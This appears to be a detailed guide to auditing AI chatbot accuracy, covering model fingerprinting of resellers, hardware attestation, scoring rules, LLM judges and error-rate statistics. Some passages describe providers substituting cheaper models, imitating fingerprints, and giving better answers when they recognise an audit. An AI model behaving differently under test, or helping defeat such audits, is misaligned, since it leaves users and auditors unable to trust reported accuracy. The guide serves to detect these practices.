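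The auditor first asks the official API to propose questions about obscure facts with numerical answers, then repeats each question under different settings and keeps those that get consistent answers. Dropping questions that a small model answers the same way usually helps. The auditor then puts the remaining questions to the official API again, to measure how often its answers differ from the stored ones. Finally, the auditor puts the same questions to the suspect API and counts how many answers differ from the stored ones.

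The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 224 questions, and the official API's own answers differed on three (1.3%). The measured rate could be low by chance, so the test assumes a true rate of about 4.4%, the top of a 99% confidence range. At that rate, 16 or more disagreements would occur less than 5% of the time, so a reseller with 16 or more fails. One reseller failed with 30 disagreements (13.4%), and another with 98 (43.8%).

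In trials with 16 models, the test detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was in the same price tier or a cheaper one. It raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself, or in 28 more in September 2026, but 44 comparisons are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 7%. In a later stress test with different instructions and settings, it raised two false alarms in 80 trials, both for a budget model that often gave inconsistent answers.

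An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67 once the questions exist. Fang and colleagues tested 42 APIs on eleven reseller platforms, and ten of the 12 that failed were selling Claude models. Seven of the platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices. The cheaper version failed on five of them and the more expensive version on one. We would expect this pattern if resellers were cutting costs, but the researchers say a failure shows only that the answers are inconsistent with the reference.

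The method assumes that the official API serves the model its owner says it does. If an AI company named one model and served another from the start, the fingerprint would describe the wrong model and every honest reseller would pass. The official API's answers can also change over time. When the researchers retested the official GLM-5 API after six months, its disagreement with the stored answers had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. An auditor using the old fingerprint might have accused an honest reseller of fraud, so it makes sense to retest the official API on the day of the audit.

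### Why a match doesn't prove identical behaviour

A pass means that the auditor didn't find enough evidence of a difference. Fang and colleagues tested nine quantized versions of two models, and all nine passed. A more sensitive comparison of individual answers distinguished four of them from the originals. A quantized model's lower precision could reduce its accuracy on hard arithmetic, for example, without changing many of the boiling points it has memorized.

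KBF is also designed to identify a model regardless of the instructions and settings around it. In a test with six combinations of hidden instructions, randomness settings and added documents, it detected all 60 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 30 trials. But comparisons of websites and APIs suggest that hidden instructions can affect accuracy, so two products with the same fingerprint can have different error rates.

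Substitution is harder to detect when only some requests go to a different model. In simulations, asking each question twice gave a 95% chance of detection once 15% to 34% of requests went to a budget model, or 22% to 55% if the substitute was of a similar class. A reseller that diverted 5% of requests would probably pass. This may not matter much for an accuracy test, because at that rate a substitute that is 20 percentage points less accurate lowers overall accuracy by one point.

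A determined provider could also cheat by training a weaker model to imitate the fingerprint. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* reports that other researchers have shown this is possible. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that methods based only on output or style often fail under realistic substitution.

If a chatbot openly routes questions among several models, the auditor can't check it against a single model and needs to find out whether different users get the same mixture. The auditor can put the same questions to free and paid accounts in several places on the same day and compare their error rates. If free accounts get 15% wrong and paid accounts 8%, the auditor should publish both figures. Even within one plan, the measured error rate may differ from the public's if the test questions trigger the stronger model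 more or less often than the public's questions do.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware can provide more direct evidence of which model is running. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents the computer's operator can't read or change. The hardware can also sign a statement of what software is running inside, which is called attestation. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to connect a model, its test score and its later answers:

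1. The auditor loads the test questions and scoring program in encrypted form, and the company does the same with its model. Neither can see what the other has loaded.
2. The secure environment runs the test and signs a record of the score. The record includes a hash of the model and of the test, which is a short code that changes if the file changes. It then goes into a public log.
3. When someone later asks the model a question, another secure environment checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log and stops if it doesn't. The user receives the answer with a signed record that links it to the model and its score.

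The auditor could also keep the test questions secret from the company, unlike in a test of a live product.

The prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, in Amazon's secure environment. It produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 300-token answer would take almost three minutes. The full-precision model produced 202 tokens a second on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). The researchers put the prototype's cost at 21.7 times that of the GPU, but their price table lists $5.80 for 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on the GPU, which is 48 times as much. The 21.7 figure matches their results for ordinary processors without the secure environment. They expect that GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times.

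Everyone has to trust the company that makes the secure hardware. The design also lets an AI company test a compressed model and then serve the full one, as long as the hardware certifies that the compressed model came from the full one. This doesn't prove that the two are equally accurate. In the prototype, the compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of academic knowledge and the full one scored 58.9%, although the two runs also differed in other ways. If a product adds web search or hidden instructions outside the secure environment, the attestation doesn't cover them.

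The largest models don't fit in a single secure environment. An alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the model. But *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this can add as much as 15 minutes for one token from a medium-sized model. The paper proposes spot checks instead. The provider runs the model on its normal machines and gives the customer hashes of the intermediate results. The customer later picks a section of the model at random, and a secure environment recomputes that section and compares the results. A provider that had replaced the whole model should fail almost any check, but one that had altered a single section out of 20 would escape a check of two random sections 90% of the time.

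### Checking a score that the company reports

An auditor who can't afford thousands of expert judgements could leave most of the evaluation to the company and check a small part of its work. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, calculate how little the auditor has to check if the company might be lying.

The simplest version is a spot check. Suppose a company runs its model on 1,000 randomly chosen questions, claims 95% accuracy and gives the auditor its mark for every answer. If the model got only 85% right, the company must have marked at least 100 wrong answers as right. An auditor who rechecks 30 random questions has about a 96% chance of finding at least one false mark. If the auditor instead tested the model on 30 questions without the company's marks, the result would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points,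 too wide to show reliably that the claim is false.

In general, to catch an exaggeration of size g, the company has to evaluate a number of answers proportional to 1/g², and the auditor has to evaluate a number proportional to 1/g. Halving g therefore quadruples the company's work but only doubles the auditor's. Couteau and colleagues prove that no method can do much better, and they give a more complex protocol that matches these rates while exchanging less data.

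The company must not be able to choose the questions. One solution is to fix the model, the scoring rule and a program that generates questions, then use a future lottery draw to determine which questions the program produces. The company has to run this test only once, and any number of auditors can check it. But the result applies to generated questions, which may differ from what people ask. If the questions come from real users, the auditor still has to collect the full sample and avoids only the work of marking it.

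Honest disagreement about marks also limits what the method can detect. If the auditor and the company would disagree on 3% of answers, the method can reliably expose only exaggerations of more than about 6 points. The method also assumes that the model stays the same throughout the audit. A company that used a better model for the auditor's checks than for the public would pass, so the proof can't replace attestation.

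### What auditors can use now

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon documented about their services in May 2026. Google and Amazon rent out secure environments, but none of the four offered attestation through its AI API. None provided zero-knowledge proofs or a certificate showing which model produced an answer. Some offered tools for evaluating models, but without signed results.

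Anthropic and Google sign some of their models' intermediate reasoning so that their own systems can recognise it if a customer sends it back. These signatures don't let an outsider verify which model wrote the final answer. Ansari estimates that attestation through commercial APIs is two to three years away, and that zero-knowledge proofs and certificates for individual answers need roughly five to ten years of research.

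For now, an auditor can use the statistical tests on open-weight models and fingerprints on resellers of closed ones. Fang and colleagues also got correct matches in all four trials where they questioned a model through coding tools such as Claude Code, so fingerprints can work on some finished products. Fingerprints would be less reliable on a chatbot with web search, because it could look up the boiling point. A deployer that runs a small open-weight model itself could already offer attestation, but an auditor testing ChatGPT has to rely largely on what OpenAI says about which model is answering.

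### When a company recognises the test

Asking more questions can't correct an accuracy figure if the auditor gets better answers than the public. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time for the auditor and 85% of the time for the public, asking 10,000 questions instead of 100 only gives a more precise estimate of the 95%. Attestation that everyone gets the same model wouldn't necessarily help either, because the company could still give that model better instructions or sources when it recognises a test.

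An auditor can get better or worse answers than the public does without anyone intending it. Staff may fix the answers to published questions to improve the product, or a system that limits automated traffic may send a fast-working auditor to a smaller model, which would make the product look worse than it is.

The best protection is to make the audit hard for the company to recognise. Well-known benchmark questions, hundreds of requests a minute and the same prompt repeated 50 times all make it easy to spot. Zhu and colleagues send each prompt to the API only once for this reason, and Fang and colleagues can generate new questions for every audit and rewrite them in everyday language. An accuracy auditor can write new questions in the style of real users' questions, mix topics and spread the requests over several days and ordinary accounts.

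An auditor can check for a difference by asking the model recent questions from donated chat histories and comparing its answers with the original ones, since the company had no reason to treat the original conversations as a test. Suppose 12% of 1,000 original answers are wrong, but only 8% of the answers the auditor gets to the same questions are wrong. Chance alone would rarely produce a four-point gap.

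Before accusing the company of special treatment, the auditor has to rule out other causes of a difference in error rates, such as saved memories, earlier messages or an update to the model. The auditor can remove much of this uncertainty by choosing opening messages donated by users who had switched memory off and resending them within days. If the error rates then match, the company is unlikely to be giving the auditor special treatment on questions of that kind, though it could still recognise the auditor's questions when no donor had asked them.

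## Scoring the answers

The auditor should settle on the scoring rule before reading any recorded answers, because different rules can give very different results for the same text.

### Exact match, claims and rubrics

Exact-match scoring counts an output as right only if it is identical to the reference answer, usually ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It costs little to run and works well for multiple-choice questions. Because chatbots usually give longer replies, auditors often relax the rule and have a program look for the reference answer anywhere in the output.

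In claim scoring, a person or a language model splits the answer into separate statements and checks each one. The score is the share of statements that are true. In rubric scoring, a rater decides whether the answer meets a written list of criteria, such as "names the current pope" and "contains nothing that would seriously mislead a reader".

Suppose an assistant gives this invented answer to "Who is the Pope?":

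"The current pope is Leo XIV, who comes from Chicago and is the first pope from the United States. He took office in May 2025, after Pope Francis resigned. Francis had led the Church since 2013 and was the first Jesuit pope."

Francis died in office, so one of the seven claims is false.

| Scoring rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed exact match | Right | The text contains "Leo XIV" |
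| Claims | 86% | Six of the seven claims are true |
| Rubric with the two criteria above | Fail | It names the right pope but invents a resignation |

The claim score also depends on how the rater splits the text into claims. If the answer had said that Francis "resigned because of ill health", one rater might count a single false claim and another might count two.

Claim scoring can overrate answers that add true but unnecessary facts. In the EBU's study, ChatGPT gave Yle an outdated answer that named Francis as the current pope and added that he was elected in March 2013 and was the first Latin American and first Jesuit pope. Three of those four claims are true, so the answer would score 75% despite getting the question wrong. An auditor can avoid this by scoring the claim that answers the question separately from the rest.

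### Partly correct answers, hedges and refusals

The EBU asked its journalists how factually accurate each response was. They found no issues in 1,364 responses, minor inaccuracies in 840 and significant inaccuracies in 464, and answered "don't know" for 41. The assistants were 50% accurate if only responses with no issues count as correct, 81% if responses with minor inaccuracies also count, and 66% if responses with minor inaccuracies get half a mark.

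Hedged answers need their own scoring rule. If an assistant says a museum opened "in 1986 or 1987", testers who mark the answer right reward assistants for listing possibilities, but if they mark it wrong, they treat it like a confident mistake. One option is to score the answer the assistant finally settles on, and to count responses separately when it never settles on one.

Sometimes an answer needs a qualification to be correct. Asked about deaths in the Myanmar earthquake, several assistants cited an early American estimate of 10,000 to 100,000. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE pointed out that this was a forecast with a 35% probability, so giving the range without the probability was misleading.

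Scoring also affects whether companies build systems that guess. Suppose a system is unsure about 20 of 100 questions and would guess five of them correctly. If refusals count as failures, guessing raises its score by five points but gives users 15 more wrong answers. The EBU cites research from OpenAI which suggests that models guess partly because training and tests reward it. If a wrong answer instead lost one mark and a refusal lost none, guessing would raise the expected score only when the system was more likely to be right than wrong. If auditors publish the numbers of right, wrong and refused answers, readers can choose their own penalty for wrong answers.

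### How the broadcasters scored 2,709 responses

The EBU and BBC study is one of the largest to score live products with a rubric. In it, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked four free assistants 30 news questions, opening a new chat for each one. The questions came from real audience searches, and the organisers chose those that the most broadcasters had covered, without considering difficulty.

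The organisers hid the assistants' names, and 271 journalists rated the responses their own broadcasters had collected. The journalists judged each response by the facts on the day the assistant gave it. A problem was "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader. Teams at each broadcaster then checked the evidence for every significant rating, and a central team checked the data again. These checks were better suited to removing unjustified ratings than to finding problems the journalists had missed.

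The share of responses with a significant problem varied by assistant and by criterion:

| Assistant | Any criterion | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |
| All | 45% | 31% | 17% | 14% |

The factual accuracy column covers only the question about facts. The EBU's published figure of 20% also includes responses that misquoted someone.

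Gemini had by far the most responses with significant problems but the fewest with significant factual inaccuracies, so the 45%, 31% and 20% figures are not interchangeable. They can't be added either, because one response can fail on several criteria. The headline *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* is wrong if "error" means a false statement. Excluding Gemini would lower the 45% to about 34% and the 31% to about 18%.

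#### The request for the broadcaster's own sources

The broadcasters asked for their own sources (for example, "Use NPR sources where possible") to see how assistants treated their journalism. The criteria didn't penalise an assistant for using other sources, but the request probably raised the number of sourcing problems. Gemini credited a source in a way that was wrong or that users couldn't verify in 54% of its responses, for example by writing "according to CBC News" above five links, none of them to CBC. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of responses. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have been reacting to the request.

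The effect on accuracy is harder to predict. The request could have steered assistants towards reliable reporting or towards an old article from the right broadcaster. Some broadcasters also lifted their usual blocks on AI companies for the test, so the assistants could read pages they normally can't. Asking a random half of the questions without the request would have shown how much difference it made.

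#### The broadcasters' stake

The EBU uses the results in its lobbying. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it and its members were pressing regulators to enforce laws on information integrity, digital services and media pluralism. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the EBU called for enforceable accountability from AI companies. The story also quotes the 45% figure, although the answers behind it were more than a year old.

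The journalists were well qualified to notice when an assistant misrepresented their employer's work, but they also had a reason to take such errors seriously. ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", where the source had suggested he lacked "preparation", and RTVE called this "a very relevant nuance". Someone with no connection to the news business might have called it minor. Outsiders could rate a random sample of the same responses to test whether their scores differ from the journalists'.

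The share of responses with a significant accuracy problem ranged from 8% at one broadcaster to 40% at another. Each broadcaster rated about 120 responses, so if the true rate were 20% everywhere, most broadcasters' results would fall between 13% and 27% by chance. The assistants may be worse in some languages, or some newsrooms may be stricter. The EBU thinks differences in strictness probably contributed, but its methodology doesn't include a figure for how often two journalists would have given a response the same rating.

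### Measuring agreement between raters

To measure agreement, two people score the same answers without seeing each other's marks. Here is an invented result for 100 answers:

| | Rater B: right | Rater B: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: right | 80 | 6 |
| Rater A: wrong | 4 | 10 |

They agree on 90 answers. But both mark most answers right, so they would often agree even if they marked at random. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

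kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two raters agree on 90% of answers. Rater A marks 86% of answers right and rater B marks 84% right. By chance, they would both choose "right" 72.2% of the time (0.86 × 0.84) and both choose "wrong" 2.2% of the time (0.14 × 0.16), for a total of 74.5% after rounding. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If each rater had marked half the answers right, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

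Comparing the raters on the errors alone is also useful in an accuracy test. The raters here would report similar error rates, 14% and 16%, but they agreed on only ten of the 20 answers that at least one of them marked wrong. A third person can settle the disagreements, and the auditor can often trace them to an ambiguous instruction.

Agreement can be high on one criterion and low on another. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, cites a study of empathic communication that compared experts with language models on 21 criteria. Weighted kappa, which counts near misses on a scale as partial agreement, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86.

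### Language models as judges

Having people score tens of thousands of answers is expensive, so auditors often use an LLM judge. To validate the judge, the auditor has people score a random sample of answers without seeing its verdicts, then compares the two sets of scores. The human scores are treated as correct, so any disagreements among the human scorers should be settled before the comparison.

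Sensitivity and specificity, the rates used for medical alerts, also apply to a judge. Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the judge marks right, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong. Overall agreement is less informative because, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) notes, high agreement can hide a difference in scores. If a judge agrees with experts on 95% of answers and all its mistakes are right answers marked wrong, the tested system's measured accuracy will be five points too low. If half the mistakes are instead wrong answers marked right, the measured accuracy will be correct.

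Researchers have found several biases in LLM judges:

- Many favour longer answers, even when shorter ones are more accurate. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the models tested did this, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise answers.
- Some favour answers from their own model family, though *Judging the Judges* found that this varied between models.
- When comparing two answers, a judge may favour one because of its position. Auditors can swap the order and average the results, or avoid the problem by showing the judge one answer at a time.
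- A judge may overlook faulty reasoning if the final result is correct, according to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026).
- A judge may prefer a confident answer even if it is wrong. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of this and recommends letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks evidence.

Giving the judge a reference answer should reduce some of these biases, because the judge then has something to check the text against. Testers still need to validate the judge.

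Using many judges helps less than it seems, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models decide whether one statement follows from another, or which explanation fits best. Based on how much their errors overlapped, the 32 judges were equivalent to about two independent votes. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the strongest models with weaker but less similar ones made the panel slightly more accurate.

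### Correcting the judge's score

If the auditor knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, a formula from epidemiology can correct its score. The judge marks an answer right in two situations: the answer is right and the judge recognises it, or the answer is wrong and the judge misses the mistake. So:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

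true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge marks 91% of answers right, with a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.90. The corrected accuracy is 0.81 / 0.87, or 93.1%. In a set of 1,000 answers, about 931 are right, and the judge rejects about 28 of them. The other 69 are wrong, and the judge accepts about seven of them. The judge's mistakes raise the measured error rate from 6.9% to 9%.

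If only half of a system's answers were right, the same judge would mark 53.5% of them as right. With these rates, the judge overrates systems that are less than about 77% accurate and underrates those that are more accurate, so good and bad systems look more alike than they are.

#### How precise the correction is

The auditor estimates sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of human-scored answers, so both are uncertain. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. If the 91% came from 1,600 answers, and the auditor had measured the judge on 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the interval would run from about 90% to 99%. Most of that width comes from the uncertainty about sensitivity, because nearly all of the system's answers are right. The paper's rule for dividing 200 human-scored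 answers would give about 170 right ones and 30 wrong ones.

The correction can also make a comparison worse. Suppose systems A and B are both 90% accurate, but B writes long answers that confuse the judge. The judge's sensitivity is 0.97 for A and 0.93 for B, and its specificity is 0.90 for both. If the auditor measures the judge on A's answers and applies those rates to both systems, A gets a corrected score of 90% and B gets 86%.

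*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real example using biology questions. With the same judge, the correction's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for the other's. A comparison that used one set of rates for both models identified the wrong one as more accurate, with high confidence. Auditors should therefore measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each system, and be wary of any correction with a small denominator, since dividing by it magnifies every error.

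### Combining a few human marks with many from a judge

Prediction-powered inference is a newer method that doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. The auditor runs the judge on every answer, has people score a random sample, and corrects the judge's overall score by the average difference in that sample:

estimate = judge's score on the rest − (judge's score on the sample − human score on the sample)

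Suppose the judge marks 90% of the answers in the sample right and the human raters mark 93% right. If the judge marks 91% of the remaining answers right, the estimate is 94%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that with large samples this gives a more precise estimate than the Rogan–Gladen formula. A refined version, PPI++, adjusts the weight given to the judge's marks. If those marks are unrelated to the human ones, the weight is close to zero and the result depends almost entirely on the human marks.

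Lee and colleagues object that the method is biased if the human-scored answers differ in accuracy from the rest, which may happen when the auditor reuses an old set. The Rogan–Gladen formula still works then if the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. Chen and colleagues' advice is better for an auditor who can draw a new random sample from the answers being tested.

Kim calculates how many human marks such a combination saves. The saving depends on R², the share of the variation in human marks that the judge's marks can predict. With an R² of 0.7, 65 human marks combined with the judge's marks on 2,000 answers are as precise as 200 human marks alone. Matching that precision takes at least 60 human marks, however many answers the judge marks.

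When 93% of answers are right, the judge in the example above has an R² of only about 0.6, despite its sensitivity of 0.97 and specificity of 0.90. Wrong answers are so rare that nearly a third of the answers it marks wrong are actually right. By Kim's formula, the auditor would need about 86 human marks instead of 65.

A poor automated judge does very little to reduce the amount of scoring people must do. In *The RAT* (2026), a judge based on GPT-4o-mini often accepted answers that people had rejected, and large numbers of its marks could not replace even a modest number of human ones. *Metric Match* (2026) describes a way of picking a representative set of answers for people to score, which reduced the number of human marks needed to check a judge by 32.5% on average. Kim also recommends giving people more of the kinds of answer on which the judge is least reliable.

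### What a small hand check can miss

Auditors sometimes check a few dozen of the judge's verdicts, find no mistakes and conclude that the judge is reliable. Oumi's hand check, for example, covered 25 AI Overviews. But a judge that is wrong 11% of the time has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 25 independent cases (0.89²⁵), so finding no mistakes in 25 cases can't rule out an error rate of 11%. To rule out 1%, the auditor would need about 300 cases without a mistake.

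The cases also have to be independent. An auditor learns less from 25 claims in five answers than from 25 claims in 25 answers, because a judge that misinterprets one answer may score every claim in it incorrectly.

A random check of an accurate system contains few wrong answers, which makes specificity especially hard to measure. If 91 of 100 answers are right, the auditor can test the judge on only nine wrong ones. Even if the judge catches all nine, it could still be missing 28% of wrong answers overall.

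The auditor can get more from the same effort by sampling separately from the answers the judge marked right and those it marked wrong. Suppose the judge marks 91% right, and people check 100 answers from each group. They find that one of the 100 "right" answers is actually wrong and that 31 of the 100 "wrong" answers are actually right. The estimated accuracy is then:

(0.91 × 99%) + (0.09 × 31%) = 92.9%

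Without the weights, which any stratified sample needs, the 200 checked answers would give an accuracy of 65%.

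## Computing the error rate and its change over time

The error rate for the answers the auditor collected is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of scored answers. Different questions on the same subject, or the same questions asked on another day, would have given a somewhat different rate. The margin of error estimates how far off the rate could be by chance.

### The margin of error for one round

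In the EBU study, journalists found significant accuracy problems in 135 of ChatGPT's 678 responses, or 19.9%. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one. If the responses were independent of each other, it would be:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.199 × 0.801 / 678) = 1.5 percentage points

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 3.0 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 16.9% to 22.9%. If auditors drew many fresh samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the margin would take four times as many responses, or about 2,700 for ChatGPT alone.

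The margin of error matters when people rank products. The four assistants' rates of significant accuracy problems all fell between 18% and 22%. With about 678 responses each, a 4-point difference has a margin of error of about 4.3 points, so chance could explain it.

The margin of error accounts only for chance variation. If the reference answers are wrong or the raters are too strict, the interval is centered on the wrong error rate, and collecting more responses narrows the interval without correcting it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends publishing the number of questions and the standard error next to every score, which is common in other sciences but still unusual in AI testing.

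### Why 678 responses are worth about 215

ChatGPT's 678 responses came from only 30 questions, with about 23 responses to each. If ChatGPT answers a question wrongly in Finnish, it will often answer it wrongly in Dutch too. Another response to the same question therefore adds less information than a response to a new question. Statisticians call such groups of related results clusters.

The effect depends on the within-question correlation, which is the share of all the variation in marks that comes from differences between questions. At 0, two responses to the same question are no more alike than responses to different questions. At 1, every response to a question gets the same mark. For clusters of m responses, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

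design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × correlation

With an assumed correlation of 0.10, the design effect is 1 + 21.6 × 0.10 = 3.16. The margin of error is multiplied by the square root of this, which raises it from 3.0 to 5.3 points.

| Within-question correlation | Equivalent number of independent responses | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 678 | 3.0 points |
| 0.05 | 326 | 4.3 points |
| 0.10 | 215 | 5.3 points |
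| 0.30 | 91 | 8.2 points |
| 1 | 30 | 14.3 points |

The correlation of 0.10 is hard to verify without the full data. The EBU published the share of responses with a significant problem, excluding sourcing problems, for the six worst and six best questions. If the other 18 questions were spread evenly between those two groups, the correlation would be about 0.04. But this estimate combines all four assistants, and each may do badly on different questions, so the correlation for ChatGPT alone could be higher.

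Miller measured the effect of clustering on MGSM, a set of 250 maths problems that each appear in ten languages, much like the broadcasters' translated questions. The standard error that allowed for clustering was 1.88 times the ordinary one, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between scores on different versions of the same problem. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error that allowed for clustering was more than three times the ordinary one.

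An auditor who has all the marks can calculate the clustered standard error instead of assuming a correlation. Miller's formula takes each pair of responses to the same question, multiplies one mark's difference from the average by the other's, and adds up the products. If responses to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, the total is positive and the standard error increases.

Ratings from the same newsroom may also be correlated, since newsrooms probably differed in strictness. Assuming a correlation of 0.05 within newsrooms, in addition to the 0.10 within questions, would raise ChatGPT's margin of error to about 6.4 points.

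These larger margins apply to claims about news questions in general, or at least about others the organisers might have chosen. A claim about these 30 questions only, which is rarely what readers are interested in, would have a margin of about 2.9 points, because the differences between the questions wouldn't add uncertainty.

### New questions or repeated ones

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of variation. Some questions are harder than others, so a score depends on which ones the auditor happened to choose. The model may also answer the same question differently each time. If an auditor asks N questions K times each, the variance of the average score is:

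variance = (variation between questions + variation between runs / K) / N

Repeating the questions reduces only the uncertainty that comes from variation between runs. Suppose a chatbot is always right on 80% of questions, always wrong on 10%, and right half the time on the remaining 10%. Its accuracy is 85%. The variance between questions is 0.1025, and the variance between runs is 0.025.

| Design | Answers collected | Margin of error |
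|---|---|---|
| 300 questions, once each | 300 | 4.0 points |
| 300 questions, five times each | 1,500 | 3.7 points |
| 1,500 questions, once each | 1,500 | 1.8 points |

For this chatbot, asking the same questions five times hardly narrows the margin of error, and an auditor who treated the 1,500 answers in the middle row as independent would report a margin of 1.8 points instead of 3.7. Repeats help more when answers to the same question vary more. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. Asking each question twice then cuts the variance by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

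An auditor using an API could also make the answers less variable by lowering the temperature, the setting for how randomly a model chooses its words. Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour under test and can turn a question the model usually gets right into one it always gets right. In one of Miller's examples, removing the randomness triples the variation between questions.

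Repeating questions is still useful because average accuracy doesn't show how errors are distributed. A chatbot with 97% accuracy might always fail on the same 3% of questions, or it might fail 3% of the time on every question. Asking again would help the user only in the second case.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on simple tasks arranged in groups of four similar prompts. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but their average score was 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and all the similar prompts. The gap may be smaller for ordinary text questions, because the test was built from prompts that at least one of five models had failed, and most of the remaining errors involved images.

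### When the auditor finds no errors

The usual formula is unreliable when errors are very rare. For two errors in 100 answers, it gives 2% plus or minus 2.7 points, which includes impossible negative rates. An exact interval runs from about 0.2% to 7.0%. For no errors, the usual formula gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the system never fails.

The calculation used to check a judge by hand works better when a test finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. So 300 answers without an error rule out error rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but a system with an error rate of 0.5% would have a 22% chance of producing the same result.

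| Errors found | Upper limit on the rate | With 300 answers | With 3,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 2.1% | 0.21% |

Whether a limit of 1% is good enough depends on the harm an error could cause and the number of users. If a health chatbot gives 100,000 answers a month, an error rate just below 1% means almost 1,000 errors a month. Ruling out an error rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 answers without an error, which is far more than experts can check by hand.

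This calculation assumes that the answers are independent. If an auditor asks 30 questions ten times each and each question always gets the same mark, 300 answers with no errors count as only 30 trials and rule out only error rates above about 10%. If the answers are independent but the judge overlooks one wrong answer in five, 300 answers with no detected errors rule out only rates above about 1.25%.

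### Comparing two rounds

The Times reported that the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews rose from 85% to 91%. Whether chance could explain a rise of this size depends on the number of answers. If an auditor tests separate random samples in the two rounds, the standard error of the difference is:

standard error = √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂ × (1 − p₂) / n₂)

With about 4,300 questions per round, roughly the size of SimpleQA, the margin of error on the change is 1.4 points, so a measured rise of six points is clear. With 200 questions per round, the margin is 6.3 points, so the same measured rise could reflect no true change. An auditor needs about 460 questions per round for an 80% chance of detecting a six-point rise. Oumi had only 158 matched Overviews for its own comparison.

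Asking the same questions in both rounds usually allows a more precise comparison. The auditor compares each question's two marks, which is called a paired analysis. Questions that are right both times or wrong both times don't contribute to the change, so only the ones whose marks changed matter. Suppose 200 questions yield 170 right answers in the first round and 182 in the second:

| Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong | Rise | Margin of error |
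|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 16 | 6 points | 6.4 points |
| 20 | 8 | 6 points | 5.1 points |
| 14 | 2 | 6 points | 3.8 points |

The accuracy figures are identical in all three cases, but the evidence for an improvement is strongest in the last. The first case is about what an auditor would see if the marks in the two rounds were unrelated. Auditors should therefore publish how many marks changed in each direction, or the marks for every question.

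Repeats are much more useful here than in a single round, because pairing removes much of the variation between questions but leaves the variation between runs. Wang gives the example of a test with 164 programming problems and two models that are each right about half the time. An unpaired comparison of single runs can detect differences of 11 points or more. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

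The auditor also needs to know how much the results vary when the system hasn't changed. *evalci* (2026), a paper about software for comparing models, warns that one model's scores on two tests can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) measures this variation with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. An auditor can do the same by asking every question twice in each round. If 5% of marks change within a round and 6% change between rounds, there's little sign that the system has changed.

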